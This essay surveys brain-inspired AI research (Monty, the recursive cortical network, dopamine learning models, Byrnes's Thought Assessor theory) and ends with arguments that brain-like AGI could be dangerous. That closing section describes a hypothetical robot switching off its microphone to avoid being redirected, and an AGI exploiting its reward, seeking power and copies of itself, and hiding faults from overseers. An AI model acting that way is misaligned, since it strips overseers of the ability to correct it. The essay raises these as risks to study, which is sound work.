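R⁻¹ converts a movement through the room into a movement across the object. Suppose the sensor is on a smooth curved surface that could belong to a mug or a soup can, and it moves five centimetres to the right. That movement leads to the handle on the stored model of the mug, but to more smooth wall on the model of the can. If the sensor finds a handle, the score for the mug rises and the score for the can falls. A matching colour can raise a score, but only a mismatch in shape can lower it, so the module can still recognise a mug that someone has painted.

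Monty can also choose a useful place to look. It lines up the stored models of its two leading candidates and moves the sensor to the point on the first that is furthest from any part of the second. For a mug and a can, that would be the handle. With several sensors, the modules can *vote*. If one module's leading hypothesis is that its sensor is on the rim of a mug, it uses the distance between the sensors to calculate where its neighbour's sensor should be on the same mug, and sends the neighbour that location. Two modules therefore support each other only if their hypotheses match on both the object and where it is.

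Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty in a simulator on 77 household objects. During training it saw each object from 14 angles and received the object's name and rotation. It then had to identify the objects and work out how they were turned:

| Test condition | Correct object | Median error in rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations seen in training | 98.6% | 0° |
| The same, with noise in the sensors | 95.1% | 3° |
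| New rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New rotations and noise | 88.1% | 6° |
| The same, with every object bright blue | 73.1% | 7° |

In another test, Monty reached 88% accuracy after only eight views of each object, or about 600 in all, though its estimates of rotation were off by 46 degrees on average. Adding voting modules cut the number of movements it needed, with little effect on accuracy. Choosing where to look made less difference. With a sensor that already followed edges and curves like a fingertip, it raised accuracy from 95.6% to 96.4% and cut the typical number of steps from 30 to 28.

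Those are good results for so little training, and the blue objects show that Monty relies heavily on shape. The task was easy in other respects, because each object appeared alone and the simulator let the sensor jump straight to any point Monty chose. Recognising a mug is also a small part of what the cortex does. The experiments did not involve language or long plans, so Hawkins's idea that people do mathematics with reference frames remains a conjecture.

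An outside researcher has since extended Monty to objects that move. Goria (2026), in *Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation*, gave it the laws of motion for solid bodies, so that it also scores each hypothesis by how well it explains an object's flight. The test used four simulated boxes that looked and felt identical but had different weights hidden inside, so a guess based on sight and touch would be right 25% of the time. After three throws, the extended Monty picked the right box 79% of the time. A separate program that used the same laws, and read Monty's list of candidates once, was right 68% of the time.

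When the separate program could consult the list again after every throw, it did about as well as the extended Monty. The benefit therefore came from repeatedly combining motion with the other evidence, which a designer could do without putting physics inside each column. With noise in the tracking, the gap between the two shrank to 60% against 52%, which could be chance. The Thousand Brains Project has proposed its own way to model how objects behave, but as far as Goria knew in November 2026, nobody had implemented it.

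### A network that read CAPTCHAs

Dileep George helped Hawkins found Numenta in 2005 and later left to start another company, Vicarious. In 2017 he and his colleagues published the *recursive cortical network*, a vision system that borrowed several features of the visual cortex. They tested it on CAPTCHAs, the strings of distorted letters that websites used for blocking automated programs.

The network stored each letter as an arrangement of short pieces of outline. Each piece could shift a little, and links between neighbouring pieces kept the shifts consistent, so a stretched "A" still counted as an "A" but a scrambled one didn't. The network stored the surface inside the outline separately, so it could still recognise a letter with an unusual colour or texture. To read a string, it first made a quick pass upwards from edges to possible letters. Then it worked back down and tried to trace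 each candidate's outline in the image. Once it had used an edge to explain one letter, it couldn't use that edge for an overlapping letter. This let it separate letters that ran into each other, which many earlier programs couldn't do.

The recursive cortical network solved 66.6% of reCAPTCHA's puzzles, when researchers considered a CAPTCHA scheme broken if a program could solve 1% of its puzzles. On a test of reading text in photographs, it beat the best deep networks with about 300 times less training data. George's team also trained a conventional deep network on reCAPTCHA with 2.3 million labelled images. That network solved 89.9% of the puzzles, but its accuracy dropped to 38.4% when the team moved the letters 15% further apart. The wider spacing made the letters easier to separate, and the recursive cortical network performed well with it.

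In *My computational framework for the brain*, Byrnes cites George's system as a well-worked-out example of the kind of search he thinks the cortex performs. The system did not lead to a general learner. Its makers had built in a lot of knowledge about outlines and surfaces, which helped it read letters but would not help with a task like planning a journey. Deep networks kept improving as companies made them larger, and reading distorted text stopped being a serious test of AI. Google's parent company, Alphabet, bought Vicarious in 2022, and George moved to DeepMind with some of his researchers.

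George's team had by then turned to the hippocampus. In their 2021 model, a program moves through a building and learns a map only from the sequence of things it sees. Two corridors may look identical, so the program keeps several copies of "corridor" and learns to tell which one it is in from what comes before and after. Hawkins gives each column a coordinate system to start with, whereas George's program has to learn the layout of a space. Both are plausible accounts of how a brain might map space, but at most one can be complete.

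### What neuroscience and AI have borrowed from each other

Neuroscience has contributed to AI in smaller pieces, though it is often hard to say which field borrowed from the other. In 2013, a DeepMind program learned to play seven Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. It beat earlier programs at six games and an expert human player at three. According to Asterisk, the system partly echoes the hippocampus's replay of past experiences and the brain's dopamine-based learning.

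After each move, the program stored what it had seen and done, the reward, and what it saw next. As it kept playing, it learned by replaying small random batches of these memories. Without replay, it would have learned from long runs of nearly identical frames, and a few minutes in one part of a game could have undone what it had learned in another. Rats' brains do something that looks similar. Neurons that fire in a certain order as a rat runs through a maze fire in that order again, much faster, while it rests or sleeps.

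The resemblance is real, but AI did not simply borrow these ideas from neuroscience. The computer scientist Long-Ji Lin was using experience replay by 1992, before the best-known recordings of replay in sleeping rats. With dopamine, the influence ran from AI to neuroscience. Temporal-difference learning, the rule by which the coffee robot updated its ratings, came from AI research in the 1980s, with some help from the psychology of animal learning. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz found that dopamine neurons in monkeys fired when the animals got unexpected juice. Once the monkeys had learned that a light meant juice, the neurons fired at the light instead, and they went quiet if the juice didn't arrive. Theorists recognised the pattern as the gap between expected and actual reward, which is the part in brackets in the robot's rule.

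An even clearer loan from AI to neuroscience began in 2017, when Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos at DeepMind improved a game-playing program by making it predict a range of possible rewards instead of the average. Dabney and colleagues then asked whether the brain did the same, and published the answer in 2020 in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*. Their idea was that different dopamine neurons give different weight to good and bad surprises:

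V ← V + α⁺δ if the surprise δ is positive

V ← V + α⁻δ if it is negative

Suppose a reward is 0 or 10 with equal probability. A neuron that weights good and bad surprises equally will settle on a prediction of 5. A neuron that gives good surprises three times the weight will settle at 7.5, where the upward correction, 3 × (10 − 7.5), equals the downward one, 7.5 − 0. One with the opposite bias will settle at 2.5. Together, such neurons carry information about the spread of rewards, which an average leaves out. A reward of 6 would be above some neurons' predictions and below others'.

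Recordings from mice that received drinks of unpredictable size showed this pattern. The neurons differed in how large a reward had to be to register as better than expected, and those that required larger rewards gave more weight to good surprises. From the neurons' activity, the researchers could roughly reconstruct the range of rewards the mice had received. It was unusual for a method that engineers had adopted because it won games to correctly predict something specific about brain cells. But the finding concerns the brain's signal of how well things are going. It is still unknown how the cortex uses that signal and its other inputs to change its connections.

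### From single cells upwards

Hawkins and George each began with a guess about the algorithm, whereas Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, wanted to build the brain from its parts. His Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005 with Swiss government money, measured the shapes and electrical behaviour of neurons in young rats and used the measurements to simulate a piece of cortex on a supercomputer. The version that Markram and 81 co-authors published in 2015 had about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses and represented a third of a cubic millimetre. When they changed the simulated level of calcium, the neurons switched between firing together and firing independently, much as real tissue does.

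By then Markram had a much larger project. In 2009 he had said that it was possible to build a human brain in a computer within ten years, and in 2013 the European Union chose his Human Brain Project for one of its largest research grants. The next year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter complaining that its goals were too narrow and that it was badly run. Markram lost control of it in 2015. The project went on to produce detailed brain atlases, computing services for neuroscientists and some medical research, but not a simulated human brain. It ended in 2023, having cost about €600 million. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024.

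Neither project found the cortex's learning rule, and it is doubtful that a perfect simulation would have revealed it. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording illustrated the difficulty in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by applying neuroscientists' methods to a simulated chip from an early home computer, in which they knew every transistor and connection. For instance, they disabled transistors one at a time while the chip ran video games. Some transistors were essential for Donkey Kong but not for Space Invaders, which might lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that those transistors were specific to Donkey Kong. The methods produced many interesting patterns but did not reveal how the chip processes information, which engineers already understood.

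The US intelligence agencies' research arm put about $100 million into a programme called Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks, or MICrONS, which aimed from the start to derive algorithms from the cortex. The researchers showed film clips to a mouse and recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre of its visual cortex. They then cut that tissue into more than 25,000 slices, photographed them with electron microscopes, and used AI to trace the wiring. The map they published in 2025 covers about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. Because they had recorded from the tissue first, they could compare what a neuron responds to with what it connects to.

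They found that neurons with similar preferences are more likely to connect, even after allowing for how close together their branches run. An artificial network that they trained on a simple task showed the same tendency. They also found that certain inhibitory neurons, which quieten other cells, preferentially target particular types of cell. These findings limit which theories could be true. For example, they count against a theory in which cortical neurons connect at random to whatever is nearby.

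But a wiring map shows the cortex at one moment, after a lifetime of learning. In machine-learning terms, it is closer to a trained model than to a learning algorithm, so by Byrnes's argument it mostly records what engineers don't need. To see the learning rule at work, researchers would need to compare the same synapses before and after the mouse learned something. They can follow a few synapses in a living animal under a microscope for several days, but nobody can yet do that for half a billion.

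### Who is still trying, and how long it might take

Most AI companies stopped looking to the brain for ideas by about 2020, when larger language models were improving quickly. The remaining attempts are small by comparison. The Thousand Brains Project, now a nonprofit in California, develops Monty as open-source software. The Astera Institute, a Californian foundation, pays for Byrnes's safety research and has funded a team that hopes to build AGI with the help of neuroscience. The Transmitter (2025) reported that Aran Nayebi was starting a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University to "reverse-engineer our intelligence" and build autonomous agents from the results.

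Companies have used particular ideas about the brain. In 2025, researchers at Google described a network whose parts learn at different speeds, a design based partly on the brain and meant as a step towards continual learning. The same year, the start-up Verses published a program that learned simple arcade-style games in 10,000 steps, using a theory related to predictive coding. None of these groups has published anything that would pass Byrnes's test. Byrnes himself wishes everyone would stop working on the cortex's learning rule until safety research has made much more progress.

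Byrnes is unsure of his forecast of 5 to 25 years, which he follows in *Foom & Doom 1* with "But who knows!" To people who think that is too soon, he points out that LLMs arrived quickly and that deep learning was a backwater as late as 2012. He also expects progress to speed up once somebody has the main idea, because engineers could then look up missing details in the roughly 100,000 papers neuroscientists have published on the brain. To people who think 25 years is too long, he says that simple ideas can take a long time to discover. He gave the range in June 2025 and repeated it in January 2026, so it is better to read it as a rough estimate than as a prediction tied to fixed dates.

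A commenter on the essay objected that a brain-like learner could have a simple core and still take a long time to build. The main ideas behind modern LLMs would fit in a 30-page guide, but turning them into today's systems took many years. The same may be true of the brain, which the commenter thought seemed far more complex than an LLM. The commenter therefore expected early brain-like learners to be weak, to need a great deal of computing power, and perhaps to work in combination with LLMs at first. Byrnes had already argued in the essay that most of the work will come before anyone is impressed. Neither has much evidence for their view, because no one knows how many ideas are missing.

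Byrnes's example of a hard problem with a possibly simple answer was the Riemann hypothesis, which had stayed open despite a million-dollar prize. Its proof in November 2026 supports his point that a long run of failures doesn't mean there is nothing to find. But AI helped mathematicians prove it, and in the same essay Byrnes predicted that LLMs would help find the new kind of AI only in the way that search engines and programming tools do, which now looks like an underestimate. A model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis may also be able to suggest learning rules for the cortex, and engineers can test a suggested rule by running it, without waiting for a neuroscientist to confirm that the brain uses it. If that proves to be the easy way to search, the lower end of his range deserves more weight than when he chose it.

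## How innate brain circuits give a learning system its goals

The goals of a machine that used the cortex's learning rule would depend on its rewards, so we could not predict them from the learning rule alone. Chen and Macosko illustrate this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself superhuman chess. Its reward function checks for checkmate and gives the winner +1 and the loser −1, and the program developed all of its strategy by trying to maximize that reward.

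Animals need something that does the same job. A reward for leaving descendants would come too late for the animal to learn from. Asterisk explains that brains instead provide many intermediate rewards, for obvious things such as food and warmth but also for play, exploration and company. In *Two subsystems* (2026), Byrnes adds that a general learner probably needs innate curiosity, at least early on, and perhaps an innate attraction to people and speech. With curiosity alone, it might spend its life finding ever deeper patterns in cloud shapes.

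### Learning and steering

Byrnes's Learning Subsystem consists of the parts of the brain that he thinks learn from scratch, including the cortex, striatum, cerebellum, hippocampus and amygdala. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. Its circuits follow a genetic plan, and he compares them to *business logic* in software, such as a tax program's rule for attaching a particular form if the company is in California. One of the brain's rules is "when cold, get goosebumps". Another responds to a shortage of food by making the animal feel hungry, rewarding it for eating, and reducing its fertility and sensitivity to pain.

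Some of these rules work without any learning. A mouse runs from a dark shape expanding overhead. The shape is often a diving bird, so learning to run by trial and error could get the mouse killed. Other rules trigger rewards and other training signals for the Learning Subsystem. On this account, squirrels and people have similar learning algorithms, but squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to win respect largely because their brainstems reward different things.

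In *Inner alignment in the brain* (2020), Byrnes assigned learning to the neocortex and training signals to the "subcortex", everything beneath it. He soon reclassified most of the subcortex as part of the learning system, including the amygdala, which popular accounts describe as the brain's fear centre. He also changed his mind about how thoughts affect the body. In 2020, he thought the neocortex could release stress hormones directly. He now thinks it can only propose this, and that innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem determine whether it happens.

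Byrnes thinks both of his subsystems are ancient and differ in where their content comes from. His division resembles the "triune brain", a 1960s theory in which mammals added a thinking layer on top of an emotional layer and a reptilian core. Biologists have abandoned that theory, partly because the earliest vertebrates already had the precursors of all three layers, and Byrnes agrees with them. In our ancestors, the learning subsystem grew far more than the other one. The telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum, makes up 22% of a frog's brain, 51% of a chicken's, 79% of a chimpanzee's and 87% of a person's.

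### The dopamine error signal

The best-studied training signal in the brain is dopamine. The standard account of it uses the quantity by which the coffee robot corrected its ratings, the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

As before, r is the reward and V the predicted value, so δ is positive when things go better than expected.

Suppose a monkey sees a light and then gets juice worth 1. Let γ be 1, and let each trial move the light's value halfway towards the reward that follows. The monkey can't tell when the light will come on, so the value before it stays at 0. On the first trial the light means nothing, and δ at the juice is 1 + 0 − 0, or 1. The light's value rises to 0.5. On the second trial, δ is 0 + 0.5 − 0 when the light appears and 1 + 0 − 0.5 when the juice arrives, so it is 0.5 both times. With more practice, the error moves from the juice to the light:

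| Trial | δ at the light | δ at the juice |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After many | 1 | 0 |
| After many, but with no juice | 1 | −1 |

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, matched this pattern to recordings of dopamine neurons in Schultz's monkeys. The monkeys had to touch a lever when a light came on to get juice, and over several days of training the neurons came to respond to the light instead of the juice. If a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fired less at the moment it was due, more than a second after the light. Between 55% and 80% of the neurons behaved this way. They responded the same way to apple and to juice, but did not fire in response to a puff of air on the hand, which monkeys dislike.

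The equation also explains an old puzzle called *blocking*. If a rat has learned that a light means food, and a sound then accompanies the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound because the light already predicts the food, which makes δ zero. But to get the timing right, Schultz and colleagues had to give the light a separate adjustable number for every moment after it appeared. They admitted that almost nobody knew how a brain might keep such a record.

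Recent experiments have further challenged the theory. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught thirsty mice that a short tone meant sugar water. With a minute between trials, the mice needed 94 trials on average to learn. With ten minutes between trials they needed only 8.8, so the total training time was about the same. With the longer gap, their dopamine response to the tone also appeared after 3.6 trials instead of 36. When the team used electric shocks instead of sugar water, tripling the time between shocks let the mice learn in a third as many trials.

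A temporal-difference model can reproduce these results if researchers set its learning rate ten times higher for the mice with longer gaps, but the theory doesn't explain why the rate should scale that way. Burke and colleagues think mice learn backwards. In their account, when a reward arrives, the brain checks which events tended to come before it, and it learns more from the reward the longer the wait since the last one.

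Other researchers defend the forward-looking account. Qian and colleagues gave animals extra rewards, which should weaken the link between the original cue and its reward. Unannounced rewards weakened it more than rewards that followed a second cue, and Qian and colleagues took this as a sign of forward prediction. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that the animals may have treated the two cues as equivalent, so that a reward after either one maintained both associations. A similar argument concerns *ramps*, in which dopamine climbs gradually as an animal gets closer to a reward. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* reports that ramps depend on the time between trials. The standard model can accommodate this by changing γ, but it again lacks a principle that predicts the change.

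Both camps think dopamine helps animals learn what leads to reward. Byrnes's division of the brain requires only this, but his account of how people come to anticipate rewards builds on temporal-difference learning. He will have to rework that account if the backward-looking theory turns out to be right.

### Why genes can't point to "friend"

An innate circuit can easily detect juice on the tongue, but much of what people care about is harder to detect. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2025), Byrnes imagines being hurt when an acquaintance, Rita, makes a remark about politics that implies she thinks he is stupid. He attributes the hurt to an innate desire to be liked. But his knowledge of Rita, politics and insults is stored in patterns of neurons that formed as he learned about them, and another person's brain would store the same knowledge in different neurons. Genes therefore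 can't specify a connection from the "insult" neurons to the circuit for hurt feelings, or from the "friend" neurons to the circuit for affection.

The *symbol grounding problem*, named by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, is the general question of how symbols in a mind connect to things in the world. Here the symbols are learned concepts, and the problem is how an innate circuit can respond to them. Learning this connection requires a signal that shows when it is right, so an explanation based on learning must also identify that signal.

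Byrnes accepts that one could solve the problem by giving up the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. A reader of *The short-term predictor* (2026) suggested a compromise, in which genes wire up a few useful connections in advance and the rest are learned. The reader gave the example of the opossum, which is born after less than two weeks in the womb and immediately climbs into its mother's pouch to find a teat. Byrnes replied that the brainstem could control this behavior alone, since infant rats appear to suckle normally after surgeons have removed their cortex. More importantly, he argued that even if some connections are innate, almost everything an adult knows is stored in places that genes could not have specified in advance, so the problem remains for concepts such as insults and friends.

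### A Thought Assessor learns about spiders

In the 2020 essay, Byrnes rejected one solution and proposed another, which he later marked as wrong. His third attempt is the *Thought Assessor*, a small learning circuit that predicts one signal from the Steering Subsystem, such as the one that makes the heart race. It receives input from many cortical neurons, whatever they represent, and learns which tend to be active just before the signal arrives. Its output returns to the Steering Subsystem along a connection that genes can specify, because the circuit has the same function in everyone. Asterisk reports that Byrnes expects hundreds or thousands of these circuits, mostly in the striatum and nearby areas.

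A Thought Assessor can learn faster than a system that relies on reward alone, because a racing heart shows exactly what it should have predicted, whereas a reward of −1 shows only that something went wrong.

A simple version has three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, for the thoughts "spider", "basement" and "exercise bike". Each is 1 when the person has that thought in mind and 0 otherwise:

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

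wᵢ ← wᵢ + 0.2 × xᵢ × (actual reaction − prediction)

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ start at 0. One day a spider lands on an old exercise bike in the basement. The superior colliculus, a visual area in the brainstem that works without the cortex, detects something small and scuttling and triggers a full reaction of 1. The prediction was 0, so all three weights go up by 0.2. Later experience separates them:

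| Event | Prediction | Actual reaction | Spider | Basement | Bike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider on the bike in the basement | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Basement and bike, no spider | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Spider in the garden | 0.20 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Basement and bike, no spider | 0.24 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Now somebody says, "There's a spider behind you." The superior colliculus detects nothing, but the word "spider" activates the concept of a spider, and the Thought Assessor predicts 0.36. When the Steering Subsystem has no evidence of its own, it uses the prediction, so the person's heart speeds up. A sentence in English can now trigger an innate fear, although the genes contain no information about English or about where this brain stores the concept.

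The zeros in the table need some explanation. The person would feel slightly nervous at first when returning to the basement, because the Steering Subsystem would again follow the prediction. Innate circuits would calm the body only after some time without danger, and this calm corrects the weights. This would also explain why exposure therapy requires people to stay near the thing they fear until the fear passes.

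One reader of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* objected that the theory predicts too much fear, because he did not think that seeing a spider on an exercise bike would make him afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes replied that it would, but too slightly to notice unless he saw the same bike in the same basement, where several weak signals would add up. The table shows this pattern, and repeated safe visits remove most of the effect. Byrnes also thinks that the brainstem limits what a Thought Assessor can learn from. If a spider appears while somebody is daydreaming about Taylor Swift, they might otherwise learn to fear her, but an innate reflex turns their attention to the spider, and the circuit learns only while attention is on what the eyes see.

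### From spiders to friends

The same kind of circuit could connect innate reactions to particular people. Many young children are afraid of adults they don't know. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes suggests that the brainstem detects an adult from simple sights, sounds and smells, and produces fear unless the Thought Assessors predict safety. A new babysitter scares the child because the Thought Assessors have no prediction about her yet. If she stays and plays, the child eventually relaxes, and the Thought Assessors learn to predict play and comfort when she is there. By the third visit, the prediction is strong enough to cancel the fear. The innate circuit needs only a rough way to detect adults, because the child learns which ones are friends.

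Laughter is more complicated because it depends on two predictions at once. In *A Theory of Laughter*, Byrnes proposes that an innate circuit triggers laughter when there are some signs of danger and stronger signs of safety. A baby gets both when a parent tickles it. An adult can get both from a joke that touches on something embarrassing, once Thought Assessors have learned to associate embarrassment with danger and the company of friends with safety. According to Asterisk, experiments on tickled rats have found circuits of the kind Byrnes proposed.

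People also react to what others feel, and may flinch when they see a stranger get punched in the stomach. According to Byrnes, the thoughts "his stomach" and "my stomach" overlap, so a Thought Assessor trained on the viewer's own pain responds weakly to the stranger's. A second innate circuit could use that weak response as a sign of how the stranger feels. Such a circuit need not produce kindness, since one that punished signs of another person's happiness would produce envy.

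In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes says the two subsystems, the innate detectors, and the learned predictors are all "rock-solid in my mind", but he describes his circuits for particular social feelings as speculative and "oversimplified at best". "Rock-solid" seems too generous, because most of the evidence for the predictors is indirect.

### Songbirds, flies and lonely mice

Some of the indirect evidence comes from young songbirds, which memorise an adult's song and then practise it thousands of times. Their dopamine neurons respond to how well the bird has just sung. In one experiment on zebra finches, researchers played noise over certain notes so that the bird seemed to be singing them badly. The neurons became less active after a spoiled note and more active when a note that was often spoiled had no noise over it. When a male sings to a female, these error signals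 weaken, and he performs the song instead of correcting it.

The birds get no food for singing well. Their brains compare a sound with a standard and produce a dopamine signal from the result, which is good evidence that brains can generate complex rewards internally. But this supports only something like Byrnes's model, because a Thought Assessor learns by predicting an innate reaction, and the recordings don't show that the birds' ability to judge their singing developed that way.

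Fruit flies are a closer anatomical match. They have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, and each kind sends signals to its own compartment of the *mushroom body*, where flies learn what smells mean. Each compartment can therefore learn something different from the same smell, much as separate Thought Assessors would learn different things from the same thought. Smell signals also go to a second area, the lateral horn, which handles innate responses. That fits Byrnes's view that learned and innate systems each need their own sensory inputs.

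The fly's brain is evidence for the general design, in which many small learners each have their own teaching signal, but it doesn't show that mammals use this design for social feelings. Byrnes suspects that the mushroom body and the human cortex share an evolutionary origin. He also mentions a 2020 study of the fly's wiring, which found that some of the mushroom body's output neurons receive extra inputs from elsewhere in the brain. Those inputs might make the neurons slightly useful from birth, as the reader with the opossum proposed.

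Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has found a hypothalamic circuit in mice for something like loneliness. One group of neurons becomes active when a mouse is alone and makes it seek company, and another becomes active when it rejoins other mice. The mice need touch to satisfy the drive. David Anderson's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology has traced another hypothalamic circuit, which controls mating.

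These results directly support half of Byrnes's model, the claim that the Steering Subsystem contains specific social drives. They do not support the other half, because touch is a simple sensation that the hypothalamus can receive without any learned concept. To find evidence of a Thought Assessor, researchers could test whether the circuit in a lonely animal responds to a learned sign of company, such as the sound of a particular cage door. They would then have to trace the response to neurons that had learned it from the circuit's own signals.

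### Marblestone's endorsement

The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who wrote Asterisk's essay, is the model's best-known supporter. He calls it a "remarkable synthesis" and thinks some of the most useful ideas for aligning AI will come from studying how the brain trains itself. His support is informed but not entirely independent, since he argued in 2016 that evolution gave different parts of the cortex their own training goals. He also helped write the 2014 paper that compared the cortex to a configurable chip. His example shows that scientists can doubt that the cortex runs a single algorithm and still accept that innate circuits train it.

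Marblestone writes that the theory is "far from validated in its details". Nobody has fully worked out how Thought Assessors fit the brain's anatomy or which circuits produce which social instincts. He thinks testing the theory would require very large brain-mapping projects and new research groups, and results would probably take more than a few years.

Byrnes points to a working example of the general idea. In 2012, Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman wrote a program that learned from videos, starting with a simple built-in detector for one moving thing making another move. Whatever caused the movement was usually a hand, so the program learned to recognise hands. Because people tend to look at what their hands are doing, it then learned to tell where they were looking. Simple innate signals can therefore lead a learner to fairly sophisticated concepts, at least in a computer.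 The program did not acquire any motives, which are the harder part of what Byrnes wants to explain.

### How much do learning and culture contribute?

Many researchers think that values depend more on experience than Byrnes thinks. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's *shard theory* is one such account. In their example, when a baby tastes juice, an innate circuit produces a reward that strengthens whatever thoughts led the baby to reach for the juice. Over time these thoughts become a "shard", a learned tendency that influences decisions when juice seems to be available. In this theory, an adult's values are a large collection of shards. Concern for a friend could form in the same way, from years of small rewards for warmth, smiles and shared food.

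Like Byrnes, Pope and Turner think that the cortex learns mostly from scratch and that genes can't specify a value such as loyalty directly. They disagree with him about how elaborate the innate part has to be. Shard theory needs only fairly crude rewards and leaves the rest to learning, while Byrnes expects dedicated circuits for feelings such as the desire to be liked.

Byrnes gives several reasons to think the desire for admiration is innate. Children want admiration from a very young age, even when it gets them nothing. Adults in every culture seem to want it too. The strength of the desire varies a lot from person to person, as sensitivity to pain does, and some psychopaths appear to lack it. Byrnes says he would be more pleased to learn that Tom Hanks secretly admired him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for his career.

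That last example is weak because attention from popular people usually brings benefits, so a learner could come to value it in general and keep valuing it where it is useless. The variation between people is better evidence. Chen and Macosko mention another kind of evidence, from patients who received electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus. Some suddenly felt despair or shame, and one became extremely generous. These are single cases, and the effects of the current may have spread, but the cases are hard to explain if the Steering Subsystem handles only bodily needs.

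The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that even emotions are largely learned. In her view, people construct the category "anger", which covers many different bodily states. Byrnes found this part of her argument convincing, so he fills the Steering Subsystem with dozens or hundreds of *reactions* instead of emotions. Each reaction has its own changes in heart rate, hormones and facial expression. Fear of a spider and fear of a cliff edge would be separate reactions that the cortex learns to group under one word.

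Culture can also work against an innate signal. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the example of chilli peppers, which contain a chemical that deters mammals by causing pain. In many societies, children learn to enjoy them by watching older people do so. Byrnes would say that another innate drive has outweighed the pain, probably the desire for approval from people the child admires. This would explain why people adopt the values of those around them, while culture determines what those values are. The account is reasonable, but it is flexible enough to explain almost any custom.

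Byrnes argues more generally that not all motivation can be learned. If somebody tells you to put pebbles in your ears, no reason they give will motivate you unless it eventually connects with something you already care about. He concludes that ethics rests on innate drives such as sympathy and a sense of fairness. The argument shows that some motive has to come before learning, but not that this motive has anything to do with ethics, since a child could start with only a liking for comfort and praise and learn fairness from there.

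The disagreement affects how much would need to be copied to reproduce human values. If Byrnes is right, people have many specialised innate circuits, most of which nobody has described. There are fewer of them, and upbringing matters more, if Pope and Turner are right. But neither side would expect a cortex-like learner with quite different rewards to acquire human values just by growing up among people.

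## Why an AGI with a cortex-like learner could be dangerous

Jeff Hawkins wants engineers to build machines with something like a cortex, and he doesn't expect those machines to have dangerous goals. In his book *A Thousand Brains*, he compares the cortex to a map. People can use a map for good or ill, but "a map has no motivations on its own", and he thinks a cortex doesn't either. Hunger, fear and ambition come from older parts of the brain. A machine without those parts would have no such drives unless its designers deliberately added them.

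Hawkins accepts that designers will have to add something to the learner so that, for example, robots sent to build a base on Mars do the work instead of lying in the sun. But he thinks a catastrophe would require two unlikely things. The machine would have to obey its first instruction and ignore all later ones, and it would have to control so much of the world's production, transport and communications that nobody could stop it. He argues that designers have no reason to build a machine that ignores instructions, and that they can add safety features, like the system that brakes a car when the driver is about to hit something.

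Byrnes agrees with most of Hawkins's picture of the brain but disagrees about how hard it would be to replace the older parts. In both accounts, the cortex proposes plans and something else judges them. Byrnes asks what program would judge plans for the Mars robots. A program that understood the world well enough to recognise a useful base would itself be an intelligent machine and would need its own motives. A simpler program would have no concept of a lubricant, or of why a machine that makes oxygen needs one, so it would face the symbol grounding problem.

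He also thinks a machine could ignore its second instruction even if nobody designed it to. In an example he takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot whose only goal is to deliver coffee sees its owner coming to ask for tea. The robot's planner predicts that it will hear the request, start wanting to fetch tea, and never deliver the coffee. Its judge still scores plans by whether the coffee arrives, so it gives this future a low score and a plan to switch off the microphone a high one. This is a small case of instrumental convergence. Nobody knows how to write a reward function for the obvious fix, a robot that wants to do whatever its owner currently wants.

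One reader asked Byrnes whether engineers could leave out the judge and use the cortex as a tool that only answers questions. Byrnes once liked this idea but came to doubt that such a tool would be very capable. He thinks people choose their thoughts partly by expected reward, as they do their actions. Someone with a hard problem learns to split it up and abandon dead ends because those habits have brought rewards before. LLMs are some evidence for this, since they became much better at long problems after companies added reinforcement learning. Byrnes said he could be wrong and didn't want to discourage others from working on such a tool.

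### Four claims

Byrnes has spread his argument that a brain-like AGI would be dangerous over several essays. It rests on four claims:

1. The AGI will need a reward function, its programmers will have to write one, and human kindness will not appear unless they include something that produces it.
2. What the reward function scores will differ from what the programmers want, and the AGI will exploit the difference.
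3. The AGI will care about results far in the future, which will make money, power and copies of itself useful to it.
4. Programmers normally fix such faults by watching a system and correcting it, and this will stop working once the AGI is capable enough to hide them.

Brain-like AGI, as Byrnes uses the term, has a reward function by definition. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that kindness would not appear by itself, using the example of a person with no social instincts who sees Ahmed queueing for ice cream. This person learns what Ahmed wants and what happens to people who queue, and may join him if they like ice cream. But nothing they have seen gives them a reason to care whether Ahmed gets any. Most people do care a little, or at least want to fit in, and Byrnes attributes this to innate rewards. He mentions psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths to care about others and only made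 them better at faking it. This suggests that living among people isn't enough to make someone care about others, although it doesn't show how much a programmer would have to add.

Byrnes is less gloomy on this point than Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, who often compares training AI to evolution. Evolution shaped people's behaviour in two steps. It selected genes that built drives, and those drives then shaped what each person learned. Programmers can write the drives themselves, so they have one less step to get wrong.

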